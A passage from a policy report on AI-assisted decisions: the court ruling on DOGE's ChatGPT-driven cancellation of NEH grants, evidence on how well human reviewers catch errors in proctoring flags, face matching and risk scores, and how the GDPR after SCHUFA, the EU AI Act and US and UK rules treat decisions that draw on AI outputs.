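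McMahon's order bars the government from enforcing these cancellations or repeating them on the same grounds. It does not forbid the use of AI, and it leaves NEH free to run its grants lawfully in future. *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, a summary by the law firm Feldesman, likewise says the lesson is that an AI-assisted process cannot justify unlawful conduct. Federal agencies have separate rules on high-impact AI, but McMahon did not rely on them.

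### The government's defence and the appeals

The government argued that a newly elected administration may change what public money supports. McMahon accepts this for future grants, within the limits Congress has set. She rejects it as a reason for withdrawing grants already awarded, particularly since Congress had told NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. The government also said it was rewarding merit and reducing waste, but DOGE had never compared the merits of any projects.

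Its lawyers argued that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he was "the final decider". But he could not explain why DOGE had spared some grants and not others, and he had told Fox in an email that the decision was Fox's.

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the relevant context in the descriptions. McMahon took this as an attempt to blame the chatbot for any discrimination, and compared it to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which would be fair if he had then assessed them, but neither he nor the government identified a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

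In June 2026 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) began to restore the grants. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026) explains that it is doing so to comply with the court order. Complying does not mean that NEH accepts McMahon's reasoning, and it does not prevent the government from appealing. The order did not require NEH to pay anyone immediately, so reinstating a grant did not mean that the scholar had been paid.

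One of the plaintiffs, a scholarly association, filed its own appeal in August 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. It challenged McMahon's earlier dismissal of some of the plaintiffs' claims in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. Those claims concerned programme closures and staff cuts at NEH, not the use of ChatGPT.

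Other courts may disagree with parts of McMahon's analysis. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that appeal judges in a separate case about education grants questioned whether such cuts were viewpoint discrimination. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued emergency orders suggesting that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in a specialist court for money claims. McMahon held that the orders did not cover the constitutional claims before her. A higher court that disagreed could overturn her ruling without addressing the use of chatbots.

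### A decision already made

The evidence suggests that DOGE intended to cancel grants before it began using ChatGPT. In a typical case of mission creep, it would have adopted ChatGPT to summarise grants and only later, without much thought, treated the summaries as reasons for cancelling them. On 12 March, the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 grants with about $322 million still unpaid, which he wrote could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate". Fox testified that he used the later review to put more grants "on the road to termination".

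The final lists allow a rough check on how much difference the labels made. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared about 40. It had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI, so about 420 went without that label. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list. If the 40 survivors were therefore all unlabelled, DOGE cancelled

420 / (420 + 40) ≈ 91%

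of the unlabelled grants, compared with 100% of the labelled ones. A "Yes" guaranteed cancellation, but the absence of one gave very little protection. If DOGE had treated the 1,057 labelled grants like the others, it would still have cancelled about 965 of them.

That estimate is crude, because DOGE did not choose the grants it kept at random. Many funded collections of the papers of famous men, such as George Washington and Albert Einstein. McMahon also writes that DOGE cancelled the 1,057 grants only because of DEI. She may well be right about the officials' reason, even if most of those grants would have been cancelled anyway because they were Biden-era awards. She considers cancelling them for that reason no more lawful.

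So ChatGPT mainly supplied paperwork for a decision that DOGE had largely made. There was still some drift in how people used its answers, because what Fox called an intermediary step reached the head of the agency as a finished rationale, with no indication of its source. For some of the grants that staff had marked "N/A", the chatbot's sentence may have been the only reason given for linking them to DEI.

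The two situations need different oversight. When staff drift into relying on a tool, testing can help because they presumably want correct answers. Anyone who had tried Fox's prompt on twenty grants and read the replies would have found it too broad. But if officials have already chosen the outcome, a better classifier will only give them a more convincing list. Such a classifier would have removed the Boston Pops from the DEI column and kept the Colfax documentary there, but DOGE could still have cancelled both.

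The court helped in this case because it had the power to ask who had decided to cancel the grants, when, and by what authority, but it needed the records to find out. The government first gave McMahon 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more after she ordered it to complete the record. Before she saw them, she had held that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had acted without authority. She ruled that it had after seeing the prompt, the spreadsheets and McDonald's email.

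## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Michael McDonald, the acting head of the NEH, was nominally a human reviewer with the final say over the cancelled grants. UNAM also had a chain of reviewers, and in Victoria a manager had signed the court report that mentioned the doll. Human review is the safeguard institutions offer most often, so it matters how often it happens and how many errors it removes.

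### How many flags anyone reads

In May 2021 ProctorU (2021), a large American proctoring company, announced that it would stop selling a service in which software flagged suspicious moments for the school to check. According to its own data, schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11% of the sessions the software had flagged. The company estimated that reviewing the recordings of a one-hour exam for 150 students could take nine hours, which few lecturers can spare after every exam.

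ProctorU had a commercial interest in this finding. It was moving its clients to a service staffed by its own trained proctors, and evidence that clients did not do the reviewing themselves helped sell that service. Higher Ed Dive reported that, under the new arrangement, a proctor and one other person would verify suspicious behaviour before the instructor received a report and made the final decision.

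In support, ProctorU cited an audit at the University of Iowa, where it said faculty had reviewed just 14% of flagged sessions. The audit's finding was narrower, as Miller (2020), in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, explains. The university's distance-education office had offered to review flags from the Proctorio software for instructors, and 73% of them declined. In their courses, someone reviewed 14% of the flags. In the other courses the office reviewed more than 90%. If flags were spread evenly among instructors, the overall rate was at least

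0.73 × 14% + 0.27 × 90% ≈ 35%

ProctorU made Iowa look worse than it was. The gap between 14% and 90% is more useful than either figure, because the software and the university were the same and the main known difference was who was responsible for review. Iowa later made review by the office the default.

Iowa's auditors worried about undetected cheating. An honest student loses nothing if a lecturer ignores a flag, but can be harmed if someone acts on it without checking it or finds it in a file months later. Neither the 11% nor the 14% measures how often either happened.

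### Fake flags in the Duolingo English Test

Even if staff open every flag, they usually cannot count their own mistakes, because nobody knows which flags were false. The language-learning company Duolingo solved this problem by making up false flags for its at-home English test, which has serious consequences for many test takers. Proctors watch the recordings afterwards and decide whether to uphold the software's flags.

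Some flags are for copy-typing, in which a test taker types out text from another source instead of composing it. The software measures how long each key is held down and the time between keystrokes, because people type with a different rhythm when they copy. It wrongly flags about 1% of those who are not copying. Proctors are supposed to treat the flag as a preliminary alert and look for other evidence in the video.

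In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) attached fake copy-typing flags to 170 sessions that proctors had already cleared, then mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling the proctors. The test takers already had certified scores, so the experiment could not harm them. The first study ran in January and February 2025. The company changed the proctors' guidelines in March and repeated the experiment with another 170 sessions in July.

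The old guidelines told proctors to look for odd eye or body movements and "irregular typing patterns". But irregular typing had triggered the software's flags, so a proctor could confirm a flag with the same evidence that had produced it. The new guidelines dropped typing patterns, added outside resources such as notes to the list, and told proctors not to uphold a flag if they saw nothing suspicious.

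| Test takers | Fake flags rejected, old guidelines | Fake flags rejected, new guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 71% |
| Western (American, Canadian and French) | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Under the old guidelines, proctors upheld 82% of the fake flags against Chinese test takers. The improvement under the new guidelines was statistically significant for that group, but the smaller improvements for Western and Indian test takers were not. In the second study, proctors were still significantly less likely to reject a fake flag against an Indian test taker than against a Western one. Belzak and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between proctors and test takers may explain this, since 70% of the proctors came from the Americas or Europe.

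Suppose 100,000 honest people take the test and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, or 1,000 people. Proctors would uphold about 500 of those flags under the old guidelines and 290 under the new ones. Even under the new guidelines, they would uphold about 130 of every 1,000 false flags against Western test takers and 420 of every 1,000 against Indian test takers.

The new guidelines also led proctors to reject more of the flags that the software had really raised, 13% instead of 9%. Nobody knows whether the extra rejections spared honest people or let cheats through, because those flags can be right or wrong.

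Together, the rejection rates suggest that 290 may be too low. If proctors reject 71% of false flags but only 13% of the flags the software actually raises, then at most 13/71, or 18%, of the software's flags can be false. With a false positive rate of 1%, the software would then have to catch more than 4% of all test takers copying. Either it does, or proctors are worse at rejecting the software's real mistakes than at rejecting fake flags.

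There is good reason to expect that, because the software had rated the sessions in the experiment as almost certainly honest, with an average score equivalent to a 0.2% chance of copying. The software's real mistakes fall on people whose typing does look copied, and who may also pause or look away as if they were copying. The researchers also left out borderline sessions that had gone to a second reviewer.

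All three researchers work for Duolingo. The nationality groups had between 15 and 30 people each. The two studies used different sessions several months apart, so something other than the guidelines may have changed. Still, one reason to take the result seriously is that a company has little to gain from publishing that its proctors upheld half of the accusations it had invented.

### Better software leaves harder errors

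Research on face recognition suggests that as software improves, reviewers will have fewer errors to catch but will miss a larger share of them. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, collected pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial algorithms had scored as very similar. They showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs each, including three in which both photographs showed the same person.

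A stricter threshold for declaring a match produces fewer false matches. Volunteers wrongly accepted 21% of the false matches that passed much stricter thresholds, compared with 8.5% of those that only a looser threshold would produce. At the strict end, the rate of wrong acceptance also varied nearly twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate, so a buyer who compares only accuracy may choose the algorithm whose mistakes people are most likely to miss.

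A strict setting is still safer overall. In a million comparisons between different people, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 1,000 false matches, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 gives ten. If reviewers accept 8.5% of the first group and 21% of the second, about 85 errors remain at the looser setting and two at the stricter one. But both the software and a human reviewer have wrongly matched those two people, and the reviewer's agreement is less reliable than it seems. The volunteers' caution also meant that they recognised only 67% of the true matches.

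Edakoth and colleagues did not tell the volunteers what the algorithm had decided, but a reviewer in a police station or an exam office already knows that the machine's answer was yes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (the EU institutions' privacy regulator), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

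### Reviewers who overrule good advice

Reviewers can also fail by disagreeing with the machine. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the European Commission's research centre paid 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told each participant which AI they had, and warned those with the second that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

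The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the one that ignored gender. Without an AI, they had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the AI that ignored gender and became a bias against women with the discriminatory one. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by following either AI throughout. They overruled it partly to suit their own preferences.

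The stakes were a few euros and the "job" was adding up numbers, so real recruiters might be more careful. In interviews, though, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Evidence from courts is similarly mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive algorithmic risk scores, reports that some judges do better than the algorithm's recommendations. But it also describes a sentencing study in which a convict's race helped predict when judges would depart from the advice, to the disadvantage of Black convicts. People also don't reliably step in where the machine is least accurate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an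 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

### A trial in child protection

The best evidence that people can use a score well comes from a county in Colorado. Its child protection teams decide each morning which reported families to investigate, and have enough staff to visit about 30% of them. For the study *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), the county randomly divided 4,681 children into two groups between November 2020 and March 2022. For one group, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 estimating each child's chance of entering foster care within two years. For the other group, they worked without the score, as before.

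Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children whose scores the teams could see. A combined index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect was also 0.05 standard deviations lower. The difference in the index was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). It is small for the average child, but much of it came from fewer children suffering extremely high levels of harm.

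The teams got this result by choosing different children to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of the children with high scores. With the tool, investigators found an injured child on about 11% of their visits to families, compared with 6% without it, although they did not normally know the score.

Grimon and Mills attribute this to a division of labour. The score summarised a family's past contact with the authorities, which workers could otherwise piece together only by searching records. It contained nothing about the new allegation, which the team heard read aloud before anyone looked at the score. Meeting notes suggest that workers paid more attention to matters such as who had custody and which other children were in the home when they had the score.

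The trial compared workers who had a score with workers who had none, so it shows that the tool helped workers but not whether they corrected its errors. To test that, the county would have had to let the score alone decide some children's cases, which was neither legal nor practical. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened, and concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is plausible because the tool does not use the allegation itself, so its score would not reflect a new report of sexual abuse from a child with no history.

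### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most of the evidence suggests they cannot. Because that assumption is wrong, he argues, the policies legitimise tools that governments should not be using.

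Green's second and more original argument is that a promise of human review can win approval for a flawed algorithm. Legislators might refuse to let a welfare agency buy a score that is too inaccurate to decide claims by itself. Once the agency promises that an official will review every case, their objection seems to have been met, although nobody has shown that officials can spot the errors. When a claimant is wrongly refused, the official who failed to overrule the score takes the blame instead of the agency and the supplier. Green would make the agency justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and win public approval before it starts.

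The approach he criticized is still in use. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as fast becoming the default answer in American policy on AI in government.

One reply is that the evidence has improved since Green wrote. Colorado's teams made better decisions with a score than without one, and Duolingo's proctors rejected far more fake flags after the company changed a few lines of guidance. If software is going to accuse 1,000 honest people anyway, a review that clears 710 of them is much better than none. The European supervisor takes another reply from the legal scholar Johann Laux, which is to design oversight on the assumption that reviewers will be biased or careless. Under this approach, which Laux calls institutionalised distrust, an institution would rotate its reviewers, have several people decide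 together, publish tests of how well they perform, and let those affected go to court.

These replies answer the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they do much less to answer the claim about legitimacy. Duolingo's old and new guidelines would both have satisfied a rule that only requires a person to review each flag, yet under the old ones proctors upheld four out of five fake accusations against Chinese test takers. Laux's proposals also overlap a good deal with Green's, since both would have institutions test oversight and publish the results. Green is right about rules that require only a human reviewer, but the Colorado trial is a strong reason not to extend his pessimism to every kind of oversight.

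### Conditions for a real review

Reviewers need enough time to check the machine's output and the authority to disagree with it. Institutions tend to underestimate the time needed, because they usually buy the software to save time. In Poland's job centres, for example, an algorithm sorted unemployed people between 2014 and 2019 into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could overrule it, but according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Colorado, by contrast, workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score.

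Even a reviewer with plenty of time and authority needs something to check the output against. Colorado's teams had the allegation, and Duolingo's proctors had the video. A lecturer who has only an essay and a detector's score of 100% has nothing comparable until she looks at drafts or talks to the student. It also helps if reviewers form their own view before seeing the machine's output, as some radiologists do.

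Second reviewers add much less if they know what the first one decided. Suppose each of two proctors would uphold 29% of false flags. If they judge separately, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will uphold only

0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 8%

or 84 of 1,000. If the second simply trusts the first, the figure stays at 290. Orion Newby's two stages of review at Adelphi amounted to little more than one for this reason.

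The figure that institutions most often have is the rate at which reviewers agree with the machine, but this doesn't show how well reviewers catch its errors. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Officers may have accepted its recommendations without scrutiny, or the system may usually have been right and officers may have caught most of its mistakes.

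A high rate of disagreement can be just as empty. Let u be the share of true flags that reviewers uphold and a the share of false flags that they uphold. With the earlier symbols, the precision after review is

s·u·p / (s·u·p + f·a·(1−p))

If u and a are equal, they cancel out, and the precision is the same as before the review. In the earlier example, the university's detector produced 80 true flags and 99 false ones, a precision of 45%. A panel that dismisses a quarter of them at random is left with about 60 true flags and 74 false ones, still 45%. A panel that upholds 87% of the true flags and 29% of the false ones is left with about 70 and 29, or 71%. Only the second panel makes the remaining flags more reliable, and the university cannot tell which kind of panel it has without measuring u and a.

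Airports routinely test their screeners by projecting the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary suitcase, then telling the screener whether he caught it. Duolingo used fake flags in much the same way. A university could take essays that students wrote in 2019, attach an AI-detector score of 100% to some of them, and count how many of these false flags its integrity officers uphold.

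## When the law treats an assisting output as a decision

Whether a person reviews an output can also determine which laws apply to it. Many rules on automated decisions cover only those a machine makes by itself, so an institution may avoid them by calling the output advice and having somebody sign the result. Courts and legislators have tried to close this loophole, mostly by considering how far the decision-maker relied on the output or how carefully somebody checked it. The European Union's AI Act instead bases its rules on what the system is used for.

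### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case is about credit. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans, and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret, citing business confidentiality, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against the company, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges there referred the question to the EU's highest court.

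Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution may make such decisions if a contract requires them, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that lawyers had long worried about the word "solely". Under SCHUFA's argument, its score was not a decision, and a lender could keep its own refusal outside the article by having a clerk approve it.

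The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023) went against SCHUFA. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software did this automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when another body "draws strongly" on it.

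The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it would not generally know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A student accused because of a detector's output can face the same difficulty, since the lecturer has only a percentage from a model held by the supplier.

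Lölfing and Boardman, two data protection lawyers, titled their commentary *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The word "can" matters because the judges did not say how much reliance on a score makes it a decision, or how thorough a review would take it outside Article 22. A figure like "almost all cases" measures how often an outcome follows a score, not whether the score caused it. DOGE, for example, cancelled nearly all the humanities grants, whether or not it had labelled them DEI. Anyone measuring reliance therefore also has to count how often people with good scores get the same outcome.

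In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA reasoning to a planned job-centre system that scored unemployed people's chances of finding work. A lower court had thought it enough that advisers had the last word. The higher court held that the test was whether the score in practice determined how advisers classified people, and sent the case back. The job centre's position is closer to a university's than SCHUFA's was, because the job centre would have both calculated the score and acted on it.

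In February 2025, the EU court ruled on a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that providing a formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

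### Detector scores and early-warning scores under Article 22

Suppose a German university runs essays through an AI-text detector. The EU court held in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, so the essays are too, and the software calculates the score without human involvement. Whether the score counts as a decision then depends on how strongly the university draws on it, which the university's own records could show. If 190 of the 200 students whose essays scored above 80% received a penalty, and hardly anyone else did, the university would struggle to argue that the score was only advice. If only 50 of the 200 were penalized, it would have a much better case.

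At Australian Catholic University, where EU law does not apply, few AI referrals seem to have led to a confirmed AI breach, so a detector score did not determine guilt. But a student can be significantly affected without being penalised, as the nursing student was when the university withheld the student's results. If nearly every high score led to an investigation, and every investigation froze a transcript, a European student could argue that the score was in effect the decision to freeze the transcript.

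An early-warning score is harder to bring under Article 22 while staff use it only to offer help, because meeting a counsellor does not affect a pupil the way being refused a loan affects a borrower. Officials use Nevada's GRAD score to allocate funding without anyone judging individual pupils, but the money goes to the district, so the pupil feels the effect only indirectly. If a university automatically refused to re-enrol students with low scores, the refusal would meet all of Article 22's conditions.

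The same score can therefore come to count as a decision under the law when an office changes how it uses it. Schools have a further reason for caution, because the regulation's preamble states that such automated decisions should not concern a child.

### Education in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, regulates the system as well as the decision. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the text as it stands since the amendments of July 2026. In education, a system is high-risk if its provider, usually the company that developed it, intends it for any of these uses:

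- determining access or admission to schools, colleges and training institutions, or assigning people to them
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone will receive or can access
- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests.

Institutions may use high-risk systems, but providers must manage the systems' risks, document how they work, meet accuracy standards, and design them so that people can oversee them. If a European university bought a proctoring system like UNAM's, the provider would have these duties. So would the provider of a tool that proposes marks counting towards a final grade.

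The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk, because a reviewer does not change the system's purpose. A supplier therefore cannot take a grading tool out of the category by calling its output advice or telling teachers to check the marks.

A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does not materially influence decisions. The system must do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. Sorting applications by course, finding duplicates and translating a transcript are narrow procedural tasks, but scoring or ranking applicants and labelling documents "useful" or "less useful"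 are not. A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for an assessment. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance, reliability or behaviour. Predicting from students' records who will fail is profiling, but merely sorting them by age is not. The Commission expects systems used for the listed purposes in education to profile people often, so few suppliers of student scores are likely to qualify for an exemption.

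One of the Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with this. A proctor sees a student repeatedly looking away from the screen and asks an AI system to "confirm or deny" the suspicion. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt the system because it improves an activity the proctor had already completed. But evaluating a student's behaviour from personal data looks very much like profiling, and the proctor had not completed the activity, because all they had was a suspicion.

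### A college that ranks applicants with a chat assistant

General chat assistants are hard to classify under the Act because classification depends on the purpose the provider intended, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company that sells a chatbot for open-ended use may not have intended it for admissions. Article 25 addresses this by shifting the provider's duties to anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

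Suppose a college in Lyon has 1,200 applicants for 200 places. An admissions officer first uses a chat assistant to translate foreign transcripts and sort the applications by course. The following week she asks it for a three-line summary of each personal statement. As the deadline nears, she asks it to mark each application out of 100, and the admissions committee reads only the 300 with the highest marks.

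The translation and sorting would qualify for an exemption. The summaries might qualify if they only condensed what applicants had written, but not if they described applicants as promising or weak. The marks are high-risk because they evaluate applicants to determine admission. They are neither narrow nor preparatory, and the profiling rules out an exemption anyway. This holds even though a committee of professors chooses the final 200. Since the chatbot's supplier did not intend this use, the college becomes the provider under Article 25.

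The college would then have the duties of a software company. It could test the marks against past applications, but it could not describe the data that OpenAI or Anthropic used to train a model. Article 25 requires the original provider to share information and give technical help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the college ignored such a restriction, it would still have a provider's duties, but the original provider would not have to help it meet them. The realistic way to comply would be to stop asking the model for marks.

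Article 25 is less certain to apply to the college in practice. The rule most naturally fits a company that repackages a chatbot as admissions software. The officer in Lyon has not altered the product and may not have told anyone what she typed. On a plain reading, the college has still given the system a new purpose, but a regulator would first have to find out. In Victoria, the department learned of its caseworker's use of ChatGPT only because a lawyer noticed a strange report.

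Applicants may get more help from Article 22, which already applies. The committee never opened 900 of the 1,200 applications, so those applicants were rejected for a low mark with no human involvement. Those rejections would be automated decisions even without the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA would matter if the professors glanced at all 1,200 files and still chose almost everyone from the top of the list.

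### Detectors and take-home essays

An AI-text detector that a university runs on take-home essays is probably not high-risk. According to the European Commission, the category for prohibited behaviour during tests covers controlled situations such as written and oral exams. It excludes checking "homework, essays, or other assignments for plagiarism" because students usually do this work unsupervised and the software does not monitor them live. The Commission's example is a tool that compares assignments with a database, as similarity-score software does, but the same reasoning applies to an AI-text detector.

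If a university used the same detector as part of monitoring a supervised online exam, that use could be high-risk. A student wrongly flagged for an essay written at home would therefore have less protection than one wrongly flagged for typing the same words in an exam, although either could be expelled. The Commission had little room to avoid this result because the phrase "during tests" is in the Act itself.

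A student's lawyer might argue instead that the detector evaluates learning outcomes, because the lecturer gave the essay a zero based on its score. The guidelines offer some support for this, since the Commission treats a learning assistant that gives students feedback as high-risk if teachers also use its reports to decide grades. But the argument would probably fail, because that assistant assesses what students have learned, whereas a detector estimates who wrote the text. The Commission could fix the problem more directly, since Article 7 allows it to add uses in the listed areas that pose an equivalent or greater risk.

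Some of the other tools discussed earlier would also change category if they were used differently. The guidelines exclude learning analytics that track students' progress and inform teachers. That exclusion would probably cover a score like Wisconsin's until a school used it to place pupils in courses. A list like Pasco County's would come under law enforcement, where the Act covers systems that assess a person's risk of offending. The court report in Victoria is harder to classify, because the Act's wording covers AI that helps a judicial authority research facts and law, but not a chatbot that helps a caseworker write to the court.

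The guidelines are still a draft, and the Commission took comments on them until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems have not started either. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classifies by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery and medical devices. Education is in the first group, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), so the December 2027 date applies to it.

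### Reliance and review in other laws

American federal agencies follow a test based on how much a decision relies on AI. Under M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect such things as rights, education, employment or access to government services. The Biden administration's earlier memorandum used the same phrase, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Agencies must put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI or obtain a waiver.

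In August 2026 the director of the federal personnel office explained how to apply the test to hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). The test depends on what actually justified a decision. If an official reads the application and reaches her own conclusion, an AI summary is generally not a principal basis. If her recorded reasons merely restate the AI's, the summary is a principal basis, whether or not she signed the form. Scores that nobody can trace to the hiring criteria and the applicant's own answers will probably count as a principal basis even if an official certifies them.

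Two of Kupor's conditions directly address mission creep. An agency must not let the absence of a flag replace a certification that an official has to make, a mistake similar to UNAM's. If an agency produces statistics about its hiring as a whole and later uses them in a decision about an identifiable person, it must assess that use separately.

However, Kupor's main purpose was to encourage agencies to adopt AI. Agencies assess their own workflows, and the guidance gives job applicants no right they could enforce in court. M-25-21 also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. It is debatable whether that exclusion covers a chat assistant built into office software.

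California narrowed its rules before adopting them. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first proposed to cover technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025). A business is exempt if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. From January 2027, covered businesses must notify people and let them opt out, Baker McKenzie reports. The rules apply to businesses, so they do not bind public universities.

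In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one but kept a test of influence. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions in education and other areas. The National Law Review (2026) says this means playing a meaningful role in the decision, which is an easier test to meet than being its principal basis. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

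Britain has moved further from a ban. As *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) explains, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and since 5 February 2026 organisations may generally make automated decisions if they provide safeguards. The safeguards apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", so an official's signature alone should not exempt a decision. But *ADM impact assessment* (ICO, 2026), a draft by the British data protection regulator, refers to evidence that organisations interpret meaningful involvement inconsistently. Unlike the judges in SCHUFA, Parliament made the quality of the review the test, so an official who follows a score in almost all cases may still keep those decisions outside the rules by examining each case properly.

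The table applies the wording of these tests to four outputs, assuming the law covers the institution and the kind of decision. The entries are interpretations, not rulings. The table omits the AI Act because classification under the Act depends on the system's intended purpose.

| Law | Flag that sends an official to watch a video | Score that an official almost always follows | Draft report that an official checks against the file | Chatbot's verdict that an official copies |
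|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 after SCHUFA | No | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| US federal memorandum | No | Depends on the official's own reasons | No | Yes |
| California | No | Depends on the review | No | Yes |
| Colorado | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| UK | No | Depends on the review | No | Yes |

A draft report can move into the last column without looking any different. If nobody had noticed the doll passage in Victoria, the department could have called the court report a draft that a professional had reviewed. Under most of these tests, institutions have to keep evidence of what the reviewer did, because otherwise a court will have only the reviewer's word.

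### The cost of a broad threshold

Critics usually object that broad thresholds burden harmless uses. Almost any software a decision-maker consults, even a spreadsheet, could be said to facilitate a decision. One commenter argued to the CPPA that its first draft would have regulated human decision-making, although the legislature had authorised rules only on automated decisions. In *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026), Marmor, Serafino and Sisto count compulsory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments among the old Colorado law's most burdensome requirements, and the new law drops both. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the change to wider concern about overregulation, which also contributed to the EU's delay.

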